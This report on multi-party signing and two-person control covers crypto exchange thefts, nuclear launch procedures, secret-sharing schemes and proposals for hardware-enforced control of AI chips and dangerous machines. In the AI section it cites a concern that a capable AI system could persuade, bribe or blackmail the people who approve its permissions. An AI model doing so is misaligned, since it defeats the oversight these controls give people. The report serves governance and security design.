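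Attackers won't always manage to falsify the display. Suppose they succeed in one attempt out of ten, and signers who see a falsified display always approve.

| Signers, all of whom must approve | Calculation | Chance that a false request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Three, all using the same display | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.1009 |
| Seven, all using the same display | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0000001 | 0.1000 |
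| Three, one of them using a separate display | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 | 0.0109 |

Adding four signers to the original three lowers the chance of approving a false request from 10.1 to 10.0 percent. Giving one of the original three a separate display lowers it to 1.1 percent, even though that person still misses one false request in ten. Sharing a display creates the same problem as custodians sharing an employer, but it can occur even when everyone is honest.

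Adding signers without raising the threshold can make a wrong approval more likely. Under a 3-of-7 rule, attackers need only three of the seven signers to make a mistake. If each signer independently has a 10 percent chance of erring and the attackers can ask all seven, their chance of success is 2.6 percent, 26 times as high as with three signers who must all agree. An operator can avoid this by treating a refusal as a reason to stop and investigate instead of asking the next signer.

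### Binance's automatic signer

Binance lost money from hot wallets, which stay connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw funds quickly. Donnelly (2026) explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that exchanges let these wallets pay out without human involvement. The wallet at the center of the theft, Binance 14, had sent 18.9 million transactions, too many for any group of people to read.

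In initial findings published on 3 November, Binance (2026) reported that the attackers had gained access to an internal signing service and used it to start transactions outside the normal withdrawal process. The campaign had begun by June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced the device, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallets. In September, fake recruiters approached a second engineer. This engineer downloaded a job-interview assignment containing malicious code, according to Greig's (2026) summary of the findings, *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*. The attackers spread to two more devices and used stolen staff credentials to start the theft on 29 October.

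| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five hot wallets send the attackers 233 million XRP |
| Not given | Wallets on two other networks follow; Binance receives an internal alert; 18,270 bitcoin leave |
| 20:20 | The attackers submit 50 signed permissions to control Binance 14, and one takes effect |
| 20:24 | A single transaction takes about $2.5 billion from Binance 14 |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorized transfer becomes final |
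| 00:10, 30 October | Binance cancels the permission |

The entries for 20:20 and 20:24 come from Donnelly, who worked from public blockchain records before Binance published its findings. The other entries are Binance's.

Greig says almost $400 million was transferred before the alert. If that is right, more than 90 percent of the money was transferred after Binance's systems raised the alarm. Donnelly estimates that most of the money was gone within about twenty minutes, which left very little time to react.

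The permissions used an Ethereum feature, introduced in 2025, that lets a wallet sign an instruction making it follow a given program from then on. The instruction must include the wallet's next transaction number. The attackers could not predict that number because Binance 14 was constantly sending payments to customers, so they had the service sign fifty copies with consecutive numbers. Once the number on one copy matched, they needed no more signatures from Binance. They also took $823 million from a second account, whose rules allowed Binance 14 to move its funds.

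The most damaging signature at Binance, like the one at Bybit, handed over control and moved no money. At Bybit, attackers had to deceive a quorum of three people. Clearer screens might have prevented this, but they would not have helped at Binance, where attackers misused an automated signer and no person had to approve anything.

Binance 14's key was also divided among several machines, using multi-party computation. In its *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, Binance said it had found no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers did not need a key, because the machines signed the requests that came through the service.

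The divided key also slowed the response. The permission was already on the blockchain, so suspending withdrawals did not cancel it. Only a new instruction signed by the same wallet could do that, and Binance had no single key to sign one with immediately. Its staff first had to develop a special procedure, and the permission stayed in force for three hours and fifty minutes.

Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reports that the FBI has blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group that the FBI also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. North Korea denies involvement. The FBI statements Greig reports concern who took the money and how they are laundering it. The account of the break-in comes from Binance, which has already revised it once, after finding points of entry other than the single engineer's laptop it first suspected. Binance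 has hired a security firm to check its findings.

### Checking the request on separate equipment

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends that signers decode each transaction with a separate program on a separate, secure computer, then compare the hash it calculates with the one on their signing device, byte by byte. This would probably have exposed the false transaction if the signers had entered the details of the transfer they intended to make.

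Trail of Bits also suggests reserving certain computers for signing, which helps against malware on the signers' own machines. But the altered code at Bybit came from Safe's website, so even a brand-new computer would have loaded the same false page. The second computer therefore needs different software and a different source for the request.

A decoder can translate only the kinds of instruction it recognizes, and somebody still has to judge whether the instruction makes sense. Even if the decoder had reported that the transaction would run another contract's code, Bybit's signers would have needed to know why January's transaction was harmless and this one was not.

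Comparing hashes by phone or in person is useful only if at least one person calculates the hash independently from the intended transaction. Bybit's three signers all signed the same false transaction, so the hashes on their devices would have matched if they had read them to one another. Even with an independent hash, a match shows only that both sides have the same data, as with the phone call to Verisign before a DNS root ceremony.

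People also check only parts of long strings. Suppose the signers compare only the first four and last four of a hash's 64 hexadecimal digits. Those eight digits have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. An attacker who can vary an unimportant detail of the false transaction can try that many versions on an ordinary computer and find one that matches in those positions. Software can compare all 64 digits every time, but then the signers have to trust the software.

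### Fixed message types and limits

An operator can also restrict what the key can authorize. Rivas and colleagues argue that Bybit's wallet was more flexible than necessary. With a simpler contract that allowed only ordinary transfers, signers could have seen every request in readable form, and the contract would have had no instruction for running another contract's code. Trail of Bits recommends disabling that instruction or making each signature valid only for specific code.

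This would have blocked the method used in the Bybit theft. The attackers could still have tried an ordinary transfer to their own address, but the signers could then have checked the destination and amount on their devices. However, a legitimate transaction like the one in January would need another route. If the operator keeps a special procedure for unusual transactions, attackers will target it, so it needs stricter checks than everyday payments do.

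At Binance, a signer that refused to issue permissions would have blocked the transfers from Binance 14 that relied on a permission. By Donnelly's figures, those transfers came to about $3.4 billion, more than half of the total. The attackers could still have requested ordinary payments from the same wallet. But Donnelly counts 64 kinds of asset in it, so emptying it that way would have taken 64 signatures instead of one, and Binance would have had more time to notice.

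Spending limits can reduce the damage from ordinary payments. If Binance had capped total payments from its hot wallets at $100 million an hour (an invented figure), four hours of unauthorized payments would have cost about $400 million. The limit would have to cover the wallets as a group because the attackers drew on many of them across roughly ten blockchains. It would also delay genuine customers on a busy day.

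However, a spending limit alone would not have stopped the worst transaction in either theft, because neither the change of control at Bybit nor the permission at Binance moved any money when it took effect. Limits therefore need to cover what a signature can authorize as well as how much money it can move. For example, an operator could limit which devices a software update signature applies to and how long it remains valid.

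It also matters where the limits are enforced, because attackers who control a signing service may be able to disable or bypass them. With a divided key, each machine that holds a share can check the request itself and refuse to contribute. Attackers then have to defeat the checks on at least m machines, so the threshold helps protect the decision to sign as well as the key. If all the machines rely on one central service to validate requests, they have the same weakness as Bybit's signers, who relied on a shared screen. Binance says it is reviewing how much its signing policies cover.

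### Delays and the power to cancel

Trail of Bits also suggests a time lock, which makes a contract wait before it carries out an approved transaction. A cold wallet moves money rarely, so a one-day delay would have caused Bybit little inconvenience. During that day, anyone examining the pending transaction on the blockchain could have seen that it would replace the wallet's program.

Whatever checks the signatures has to enforce the delay too. If Bybit had only told its staff to wait a day before submitting transactions, the attackers could still have submitted this one immediately, as they did. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares signed transactions with the company's policies. Without a time lock, though, such a service might have had only moments to flag the transaction.

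A delay also doesn't help if nobody reviews the transaction during it, or if the reviewers rely on the same falsified display. Sky Mavis took six days to discover the Ronin theft, so a one-day delay might not have helped. Delays are harder to use with hot wallets because customers expect their money quickly. An exchange could delay only large or unusual payments, but thieves who know the rule can split a large payment into small ones.

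Somebody must also be able to cancel the transaction during the delay. If that takes the same quorum as approval, the operator has to gather people who have just approved the transaction and persuade them that they were wrong. A separate group with its own keys can act faster, especially if it has practiced. Its keys should only be able to stop transactions, so that a thief who steals them can cause disruption but cannot take money.

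That disruption can still be serious. Suppose any one of seven people can cancel a transaction, and each has a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, as in the earlier examples. There is a 30 percent chance that at least one of them could block legitimate business. Requiring two people to cancel lowers that chance to 4.4 percent but makes an emergency stop slower. Another option is to let one person impose a short pause and require a larger group to extend it.

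Cancellation works best before a transaction takes effect. After the Binance theft, the company's partners used such a power to freeze some of the stolen tokens, and Binance said about $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted in total. Donnelly estimated that the thieves held another $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze.

Some verifiers cannot check whether a signature has been canceled. A DNS resolver, for example, has no list of canceled signatures to consult, so after a mistaken signature the root operator would have to either give up the KSK or wait for the signature to expire.

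## Two-person control and split knowledge in military practice

Unlike Bybit's signers, who were supposed to judge each transaction but lacked the means to do so, US nuclear missile crews are supposed to check only that a launch order is genuine, not whether it is wise. Only the President can decide to give one. To stop anyone else from using the weapons, the US military relies on locks, codes and strict rules about working in pairs.

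*Two-Person Control* (Robert Pedersen, 2017), a history written for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, traces two-person rules to the protection of money and other valuables nearly a century before anyone split the atom.

### Two people who understand the task

The simplest rule is the no-lone zone, which NIST's glossary entry *no-lone zone (NLZ)* defines as a space where, whenever anyone is inside, at least two cleared people must remain within sight of each other. Unlike two-person control, this definition does not require each person to understand what they see well enough to recognize a wrong act.

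The U.S. Air Force applies both rules to nuclear weapons. Each member of a team must have passed a reliability screening, know the safety and security requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and have completed the relevant training. Two cleared people without this knowledge and training could therefore satisfy the no-lone rule next to a warhead, but they could not supervise a repair. The standard in a 1987 report on chemical munitions, quoted by Robert Pedersen, was only that two people be within observation range of each other.

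A change to the Minuteman missile force in the 1970s shows why the distinction matters. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, the Air Force cut the number of crew members by a third and let one of the two officers on duty sleep inside the launch control center. A sleeping officer cannot detect anything, so the Air Force also modified the equipment to prevent the officer who was awake from launching alone.

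Screening is meant to make each person more trustworthy, which helps a pair more than an individual. If it halves the chance that any one person is dishonest, it cuts the chance that both members of a pair are dishonest to a quarter of what it was, provided the two are independent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires screening for people who handle weapons, control access to them, or have access to the sealed authenticators used to check orders.

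The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars officials with access to a category of secrets called Sigma 14 from serving on any two-person team that could get access to a weapon. Sigma 14 includes ways to bypass a weapon's safeguards, so the rule keeps that knowledge away from the people with the best opportunity to use it.

Cryptographic keys and manuals fall under a related rule called two-person integrity. According to Integrated Publishing's *Two-Person Integrity*, two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles the material. The storage container has two combination locks, and nobody may have both combinations. The key inside is not split, so the two people must watch each other once the container is open.

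None of this helps much if an attacker can coerce both people. In 1983, robbers at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport poured flammable liquid over the two guards who had the keys and combinations to the vault, then left with three tons of gold. An insider had told them which guards to threaten. In 2004, a gang threatened the families of two officials who held keys to the Northern Bank vault in Belfast, and the officials helped the gang take £26.5 million. Military units are better guarded than warehouses, but keeping the unlock code elsewhere is a more reliable protection, because an attacker can't force a crew to reveal a code it doesn't have.

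### Checking an order against a sealed authenticator

The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), whose glossary supplies many of NIST's definitions, describes authentication partly as protection against fraudulent messages. For a nuclear order, the crew performs this check with a sealed authenticator, a code printed on a card inside an opaque cover. In outline, it works like this:

1. A coded message arrives, and both officers read it.
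2. They take the matching authenticator from a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks.
3. They break the seal and compare the code on the card with the one in the message.
4. If the codes match and the message has the correct form, they treat the order as genuine.

The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes how the crew in a Minuteman launch center responds to a launch message. The crew unlocks a small red safe that contains two launch keys. The commander then calls out codes to verify the message, and the deputy repeats them.

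The real format of an authenticator is not public, but suppose it had six characters, each a letter or a digit. There would be about 2.2 billion possible codes, so an impostor who sent one false order would have almost no chance of guessing the right one, but would succeed every time after seeing the card.

An authenticator is a secret that the sender and the crew both hold, whereas a DNS resolver's trust anchor can be public. Either the sender or the crew could therefore use the authenticator to compose a message that passes the check. Simmons (1990) makes this point in *How to (Really) Share a Secret* about all single-key systems, in which sender and receiver must trust each other completely. The seal and the two locks reduce the need for trust, because a crew member who wanted to forge an order would need the other officer's help to reach the card and would leave a broken seal.

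As with a digital signature, a match shows only that the sender had the right code, not that the sender was entitled to use it or that the President was well informed.

### Unlock codes entered in two halves

A crew with a genuine order may still need a code to use the weapon. Many US warheads have a permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps the arming circuits disabled until somebody enters the right code. Bombers and intercontinental missiles also have coded locks outside the warhead. On the missiles, this lock is called the positive enable system, and it requires a code before launch.

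In June 1962, President Kennedy issued a memorandum on PALs for weapons assigned to NATO. Robert Pedersen quotes an attachment in which Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four aims for the locks. They were to guard against "an individual psychotic", satisfy the legal and political requirements for US control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops during a crisis or battle, and make weapons useless to anyone who seized them. Two-person control can help guard against a disturbed individual, but it offers little protection against a whole unit that wants to use its weapons or an army that captures them.

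Early PALs were combination locks with two separate codes. Later ones were electromechanical, and a two-person team entered the codes through a portable box. A 1973 Sandia report, quoted by Robert Pedersen, describes how two people changed the code under split knowledge, each setting half of it. On a five-digit lock, each person set two digits, and both could see the middle one.

This split has the same weakness as a safe combination cut in half, since either person has only 100 possible codes left to try. Random components that add up to the code would avoid the problem, but a mechanical lock cannot add them. The second person's presence therefore had to make up for the weakness.

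Some modern warheads can also disable their own critical components on command, and others may do so when they detect tampering. Even so, the 2024 instruction defines use control only as measures that permit authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. It defines "prevent" as making an event less likely, with no guarantee that it won't happen. A delay that is long enough to stop a soldier who has ten minutes alone with a warhead may not stop a thief who has plenty of time.

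Minuteman launch codes are slow to change because each missile is in a separate silo. At Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, crews have to visit the missile sites every year to change the codes, and a visit can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. DNS resolvers can receive a new trust anchor over the network, but a missile that accepted a new code that way would give attackers another way in.

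The public rules describe the locks' purpose and who may work near them. The current code lengths, exactly how officials distribute the codes, and the known methods of bypassing the locks remain secret. The 2024 instruction refers to classified companion documents on controlling the use of nuclear weapons, protecting the coding equipment, and securing the communications that carry orders. It also reflects the department's newer concern about digital access. The fourth safety standard in the 2014 manual required "adequate security", whereas the new version explicitly covers unauthorized access "by physical or digital means".

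### Two officers, two crews

Minuteman launch centers add a threshold by requiring at least two people to act at the same time. In the older arrangement preserved at Delta One in South Dakota, two officers had to turn two keys in unison, and the switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not reach both. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* describes a newer console with one key and three other switches. All four must be turned at the same time, which one person cannot do with two hands.

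The sequence is:

1. Both officers in a launch center complete the key turn, which sends one launch vote to the missiles.
2. A second launch center does the same. National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* explains that at Delta One an airborne command post could also cast the second vote.
3. After two votes, the missiles can launch.

A vote can cover any number of missiles in the crew's squadron, according to 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. Crews can therefore launch missiles they don't normally look after, including missiles whose own launch center has been destroyed.

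The network also lets one launch center try to inhibit a launch, but F.E. Warren says that multiple other centers can override it if the launch is authorized. A single rogue crew therefore cannot start a launch or reliably stop an authorized one.

The system therefore has one threshold nested inside another. A Minuteman squadron has five launch centers with two officers in each. Two votes require both officers in each of two centers, so at least four people must cooperate, and they must include two complete crews. Of the 210 possible groups of four officers, only ten consist of two complete crews.

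If each officer independently had a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, as in the earlier examples, the chance that both officers in a given crew were dishonest would be 0.0025. The chance of at least two such crews among five would be about one in 16,000. If any four of the ten officers could launch, the chance would be about one in 970. Grouping people into crews therefore makes misuse about 16 times less likely without adding anyone. (The advantage shrinks if crewmates influence each other, which seems likely for two people who spend long shifts in the same small room.)

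These figures leave out the enable code. A launch requires the code as well as the votes, so two dishonest crews without the code could not launch the missiles.

### A genuine order and a right one

The mechanisms answer different questions:

| Question | What settles it | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Is the order genuine and in the correct form? | Authenticators and message codes | Both officers in each crew |
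| Can anyone carry it out? | Unlock codes, launch keys and votes | Higher command and at least two crews |
| Is it the right decision? | The President's judgment | The President, who may consult advisers |

When a crew turns its keys, it confirms that it has received a valid order and is carrying it out. The Air Force calls this a "vote", but the crew is not deciding whether to go to war.

There are several reasons to keep the crews out of the launch decision. In a democracy, the choice belongs to an elected leader, and a veto would hand part of it to junior officers. The crews, sitting underground with a coded message, also cannot tell whether an attack is under way or whether diplomacy has failed. If each crew decided for itself, some might launch and others refuse, producing a partial attack that nobody had planned. An enemy might also gamble that enough crews would refuse for it to survive.

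Military law requires the officers to use some judgment, because they must refuse a clearly illegal order. But they would not be able to tell whether a legal order was wise.

Under this arrangement, no second person has to approve a US president's order to use nuclear weapons. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, quote Richard Nixon telling members of Congress in 1973 that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* finds that practically every nuclear-armed state appears to concentrate the authority to order nuclear use in one person.

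Critics want to change the president's authority to order a nuclear strike. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) records a hearing on the issue. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) argues for major changes to restrain a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause, and to stop the system from pushing presidents into hasty retaliation.

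A second official could help with the first problem, since a country that starts a nuclear war has time to consult. For retaliation, finding another official during an attack could use up the few minutes available, so it may be better to remove the need for such a quick decision. Adding missile crews would help with neither problem, because they would all be checking the same genuine order.

### Shared control at Sandia

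Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, connected these practices with secret sharing in a series of papers in the late 1980s. He regarded the two-man rule for nuclear weapons as the model case, and threshold schemes such as Shamir's as its natural generalization. But he thought real organizations needed more than "any m of n".

Simmons gives the example of a treaty under which an action requires two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American one. A 4-of-n rule would not work, because four Americans could act alone. He calls a scheme with a separate threshold for each team "compartmented."

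A simple version adds two secrets together. Suppose the code is 11 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, as in the earlier examples. The American component is 6 and the Russian one is 5.

| Team | Polynomial | Officer 1's share | Officer 2's share | Recovered component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 6 + 2x | 8 | 10 | 2·8 − 10 = 6 |
| Russian | 5 + 3x | 8 | 11 | 2·8 − 11 = 5 |

Adding the components gives 11. Any number of Americans can recover the 6, but the Russian component could still be anything from 0 to 16, so they learn nothing about the code.

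NATO's procedure for American weapons assigned to allied forces has a similar structure, though it uses orders instead of shares. Under the Department of Defense's 2014 manual, a US unit keeps custody of the weapons and transfers them to the allied unit only after valid orders have arrived through both channels, apparently the American and NATO ones.

The states in a treaty scheme must also decide who deals the shares. Ingemarsson and Simmons, in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, call the earlier schemes "autocratic" because each depends on a single person or device that every participant trusts unconditionally. Two rival states are unlikely to agree on such a dealer, so the paper describes how the participants can set up a scheme themselves.

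Sharing control among officers of different ranks requires a different kind of rule. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* gives the example of a tactical missile that any two colonels or any three majors can enable. One colonel and two majors should also be able to enable it, since a colonel should be able to do whatever a major can. Two independent threshold schemes, one for each rank, would not allow this.

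Shamir's suggestion of giving senior people more shares works. If the threshold is six, for example, each colonel could get three shares and each major two. Two colonels then have six shares between them, as do three majors, and a colonel with two majors has seven. A colonel and one major have five, which is too few. But the most senior people then have the most secret material to protect, and the scheme can become unmanageable with several ranks.

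Simmons preferred to give everyone a single point whose position determined how much it counted. The secret is the point where a secret plane crosses a public line. The majors' points are scattered over the plane, so three of them determine the plane and therefore the crossing. The colonels' points all lie on a line in the plane that passes through the secret, so two colonels can draw that line and find where it meets the public one. A colonel and two majors also have three points that determine the plane. The line through one colonel's point and one major's point misses the secret.

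Simmons also considered a decapitation attack, a surprise attack that destroys the headquarters before it can send out the launch codes. Suppose a missile battery has twelve officers, and in peacetime even all twelve together should be unable to launch. The commander could protect against decapitation by unlocking the missiles whenever tension rises, but that is when an unauthorized launch is most worrying.

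Simmons proposed distributing the shares in advance and keeping one extra piece of information at headquarters. In a simple version, the missile's code is again 11. The twelve officers have shares of the number 4, which any two of them can recover, and the commander has the number 7. Even if all twelve officers pool their shares in peacetime, they learn only the 4, and every code remains possible. When the commander sends the 7, any two officers can add it to the 4 to get the code. For a second missile with the code 15, the officers could use the same shares and the commander would send 11.

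Advance distribution matters because a courier can deliver twelve long codes in quiet times, but congested or damaged communications may carry only one short message in a crisis. The low threshold makes sense only in a crisis. If each officer had a 5 percent chance of being dishonest, there would be a 12 percent chance that at least two of the twelve were dishonest, so a permanently active battery would be far too dangerous.

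Ending the alert is harder. The officers may have kept the 7, so the missile must stop accepting 11. Simmons suggests changing the expected code automatically, perhaps once a day, or giving the missile's controller a stored list. A recall order would move the controller to the next code on the list and make it produce a number that the battery could send back as proof. In the simple version above, the controller would also have to hide the 4 from the officers, because one who remembered it could act alone at the next alert.

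Two more of Simmons's requirements concern errors. Officers who enter a warhead's code incorrectly should find out before launch, not when the warhead fails to explode at the target. As in Shamir's scheme, extra shares let them check the result and correct mistakes, but tolerating errors can weaken the threshold. If a two-person scheme accepted two entries even when one was wrong, one officer could succeed alone by entering a real share and a random number. Simmons estimates that two-person control needs about four entries if it must also correct one wrong entry and confirm the result.

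It is not public whether any deployed weapon uses these schemes. Military two-person control does not require them, since two locks on a safe can enforce it without cryptography.

### The report of three Russian briefcases

Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* (1995) introduces threshold schemes with a report that control of Russia's nuclear weapons used a "two-out-of-three" mechanism involving the president, the defense minister and the defense ministry. The report comes from a single paragraph in Time magazine of 4 May 1992.

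TIME's *Where Is the Football* says the former Soviet Union had three working sets of briefcase controls. President Boris Yeltsin's set could be used only together with Defense Minister Yevgeni Shaposhnikov's. The Defense Ministry usually held the third, which could replace either of the others. Western intelligence lost track of the third set after the failed coup of August 1991, then located it with the ministry's chief of staff.

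If the third set could replace the president's, the two military holders could act without the president. The rule would formally be two of three, but one organization would have enough devices to meet it.

Other accounts do not fit the report well. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* cites an official named Stepankov, who said that before the Soviet collapse at least three people had identical briefcases and that all three could use the codes to authorize nuclear weapons. He did not mention a two-of-three rule. General Mikhail Moiseyev, one of the three, said he had changed the codes during the coup and made all the briefcases useless, which would mean that one general could disable the arrangement.

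The same article distinguishes authorizing codes from separate "enabling" controls, and concludes that the authorizing codes were neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. The Moscow Times' *Russia Anxious to Take Over Nuclear Arsenal* describes a secret protocol in which Yeltsin set out how the arsenal should be controlled. It also reports an interviewer's claim that the actual controls were inside the Russian Defense Ministry.

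The two-of-three story is therefore a press report about who had to cooperate in 1992, and the evidence on it conflicts. It does not show that the briefcases contained shares of a secret, or how Russia's arrangements work today.

### Always and never

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes the basic conflict in controlling nuclear weapons as the "always-never dilemma". Political leaders want the weapons always to work when ordered, even after a surprise attack, and never to be used without permission. They also demand a high degree of civilian control, which can make both goals harder to reach.

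The Minuteman votes show how the first two diverge. Suppose an attack has an independent 50 percent chance of destroying each of a squadron's five launch centers.

| Votes required | Chance that enough launch centers survive | Chance of enough dishonest crews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 percent | 1 in 80 |
| 2 | 81 percent | 1 in 16,000 |
| 4 | 19 percent | 1 in 5 billion |

Requiring two votes instead of one greatly reduces the danger of misuse and only modestly reduces readiness. Requiring four makes misuse almost impossible on these assumptions, but the squadron would probably be unable to respond to an attack. An airborne command post that can cast a vote improves the odds of a response without lowering the threshold.

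The case for tight control is that an unauthorized launch might kill millions of people and start a war, and nobody could call the missiles back. Keeping the codes at a high level also protects against a commander in the field who loses contact with headquarters and assumes the worst. A government that trusts its locks can disperse its weapons in a crisis with less fear of losing control of them.

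Advocates of readiness reply that a code can fail to arrive. If an enemy thinks that destroying a few headquarters would prevent retaliation, the locks make a first strike more attractive. Leaders also have less reason to launch before they are sure an attack is real if their forces can retaliate without a code from a vulnerable headquarters.

Submarines illustrate the second argument. According to a Brookings study cited by Robert Pedersen, the missiles on US submarines had no PALs as of 1987. The Navy relied instead on requiring many people for a launch. The captain announced the order to the whole crew, two teams of officers verified it, and crew members outside the launch sequence handed over the keys. Submarines are hard for outsiders to seize and may be hard to reach by radio, so a lock with a code held ashore would have added less protection and more risk than on a weapon stored in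 an allied country. Without such a lock, however, a whole crew that agreed to launch would not have needed a code from ashore.

Prepositioned shares and airborne votes ease the conflict by letting commanders loosen control at short notice. The conflict remains because someone must still decide when to do so, probably with poor information. An article in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can combine the flexibility that fighting requires with the control needed to prevent unauthorized launches. Once a president has authorized a first limited strike, safeguards that mainly work before authorization have less effect, just when a mistake could widen the war. The article recommends relying less on plans for limited nuclear strikes, which would reduce the need to loosen control.

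## Applying these practices to keys that authorize AI actions

Some researchers want AI chips and dangerous machines to work only with signed permission, which would create new root signing keys. Such a key could sign rules that AI chips enforce, such as a limit on the size of models anyone may train. It could also release encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, or approve a single consequential act, such as an AI system changing the settings of a power grid.

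| What the key authorizes | What a thief could do | What happens if the operator loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI chips | Lift the limits, or shut the chips down | The old rules stay in force, or the chips stop when the rules expire |
| Release of model weights | Copy the model for good | Nobody can unlock the weights |
| One act | Approve acts of that kind | Acts have to wait |

Custodians could also use Shamir's scheme to split the key that decrypts the weights, but the machine that recombines the shares could then keep the key. Using a signature to authorize a secure chip to decrypt the weights avoids this risk.

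### Proof-checking hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would put a mathematical check between AI systems and dangerous machines. They call it a provable contract, meaning secure hardware that lets a device act only if the action meets a formal specification. For a machine that makes DNA, it could work like this:

1. People write the specification, for example that the machine must never produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens.
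2. An AI system writes the control program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small checker inside the machine goes through the proof step by step.
4. The machine runs the program only if every step is correct.

Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is very hard. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is only 300 lines long, short enough for several people to read in full. People therefore don't have to trust an AI system that writes a program and its proof, as long as the system cannot change the checker.

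Specifications need updating, and the proposal includes "meta-contracts" that control changes, for instance by setting a voting procedure. If changes require a vote, the voters take on the role of key custodians. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it dangerous to give small groups power over weapons or laboratories, because a very capable AI system could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. A provable contract would protect a laboratory's staff from that pressure, since they couldn't override the contract. But an attacker could instead pressure the people who vote on the specification.

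The proof also covers only what the specification mentions, so a pathogen missing from the list would pass. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the hardware destroy its keys when it detects tampering, but they acknowledge that anyone could then disable a machine by tampering with it.

### flexHEG and its signed rules

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed proposal, called flexHEG, for the chips that train and run AI models. Each chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect, encrypt or block it. The guarantee processor could stop a training run that exceeds a set number of operations, or encrypt the finished weights so that they work only on other chips of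 the same kind.

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, and changing them requires signatures from k of n approvers, such as governments. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a multisignature check much like the one in The Update Framework. The processor counts valid signatures from different approvers and accepts the new firmware once it has k of them. An old version with known flaws would also pass this check because its signatures are still valid. The processor must therefore separately reject version numbers that are too low.

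Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different changes. A new version of the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a fixed range. An update could also change the list of approvers or the thresholds themselves, and this needs the highest threshold. Otherwise, a smaller majority could add enough allies to the list to pass any change.

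Operators might not install a rule they dislike. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that chips stop working unless they regularly receive a signed license, which specifies the oldest firmware version still allowed. With three-month licenses, an operator could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licenses reduce this delay but make more work for operators. The licenses can arrive by any route, including a one-way connection, so they work for chips that operators keep off the internet.

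Dalrymple (2025), a co-author of the 2024 report, asked in the talk *flexHEG* for much faster rule changes, "every 10 minutes maybe", so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. Dalrymple also wants a quorum to be able to change the quorum, so that one country or a small group could start the scheme and admit others later without making new chips. Under the same proposal, some updates would permanently narrow what later updates can do, so that approvers can make promises they cannot break.

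A permanent promise can also make a mistake permanent. Petrie and Aarne discuss a fallback set of rules that chip owners could always return to, whatever the approvers decide. If somebody found a security flaw in the fallback, the approvers could not force owners to fix it. Many useful promises are also hard to express in code, such as a promise that future rules won't put particular states at a disadvantage (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

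### What exists so far

Most of this is still at the design stage. Petrie and colleagues described a prototype that was made from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 per unit and was not meant to meet all of their security requirements. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports a successful demonstration and about $4 million in funding for flexHEG projects in November 2024.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes in detail a simpler device that only switches chips off. Each chip would have thousands of small circuits, each controlling an essential operation and needing regular signed licenses. A thief who bypassed one circuit would gain little, because the others would still make the computation fail.

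*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to control AI through hardware. The table combines some of those ratings with the state of flexHEG.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies cut off customers who break the rules | In use |
| Chips prove which firmware they are running | On sale, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
| flexHEG | Demonstrated without full security |
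| Off-switches throughout the chip | Designed, but needs more research |
| Several parties must sign before a training run starts | No prototype |

Ansari compares the last mechanism to the two-person rule for nuclear launches and lists what its supporters have yet to work out, including who would sign and what happens if a signer doesn't respond.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer starts work on building flexHEG into its chips, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure.

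### The DNS root and missile crews as models

The custodians of AI keys could borrow from the DNS root ceremony or from military practice, but neither model fits every use.

| | DNS root | Missile crews | Keys for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks | Minutes | Weeks for changing custodians, minutes for a stop |
| Secrecy | Public sessions | Secret codes and orders | Public rules, some confidential requests |
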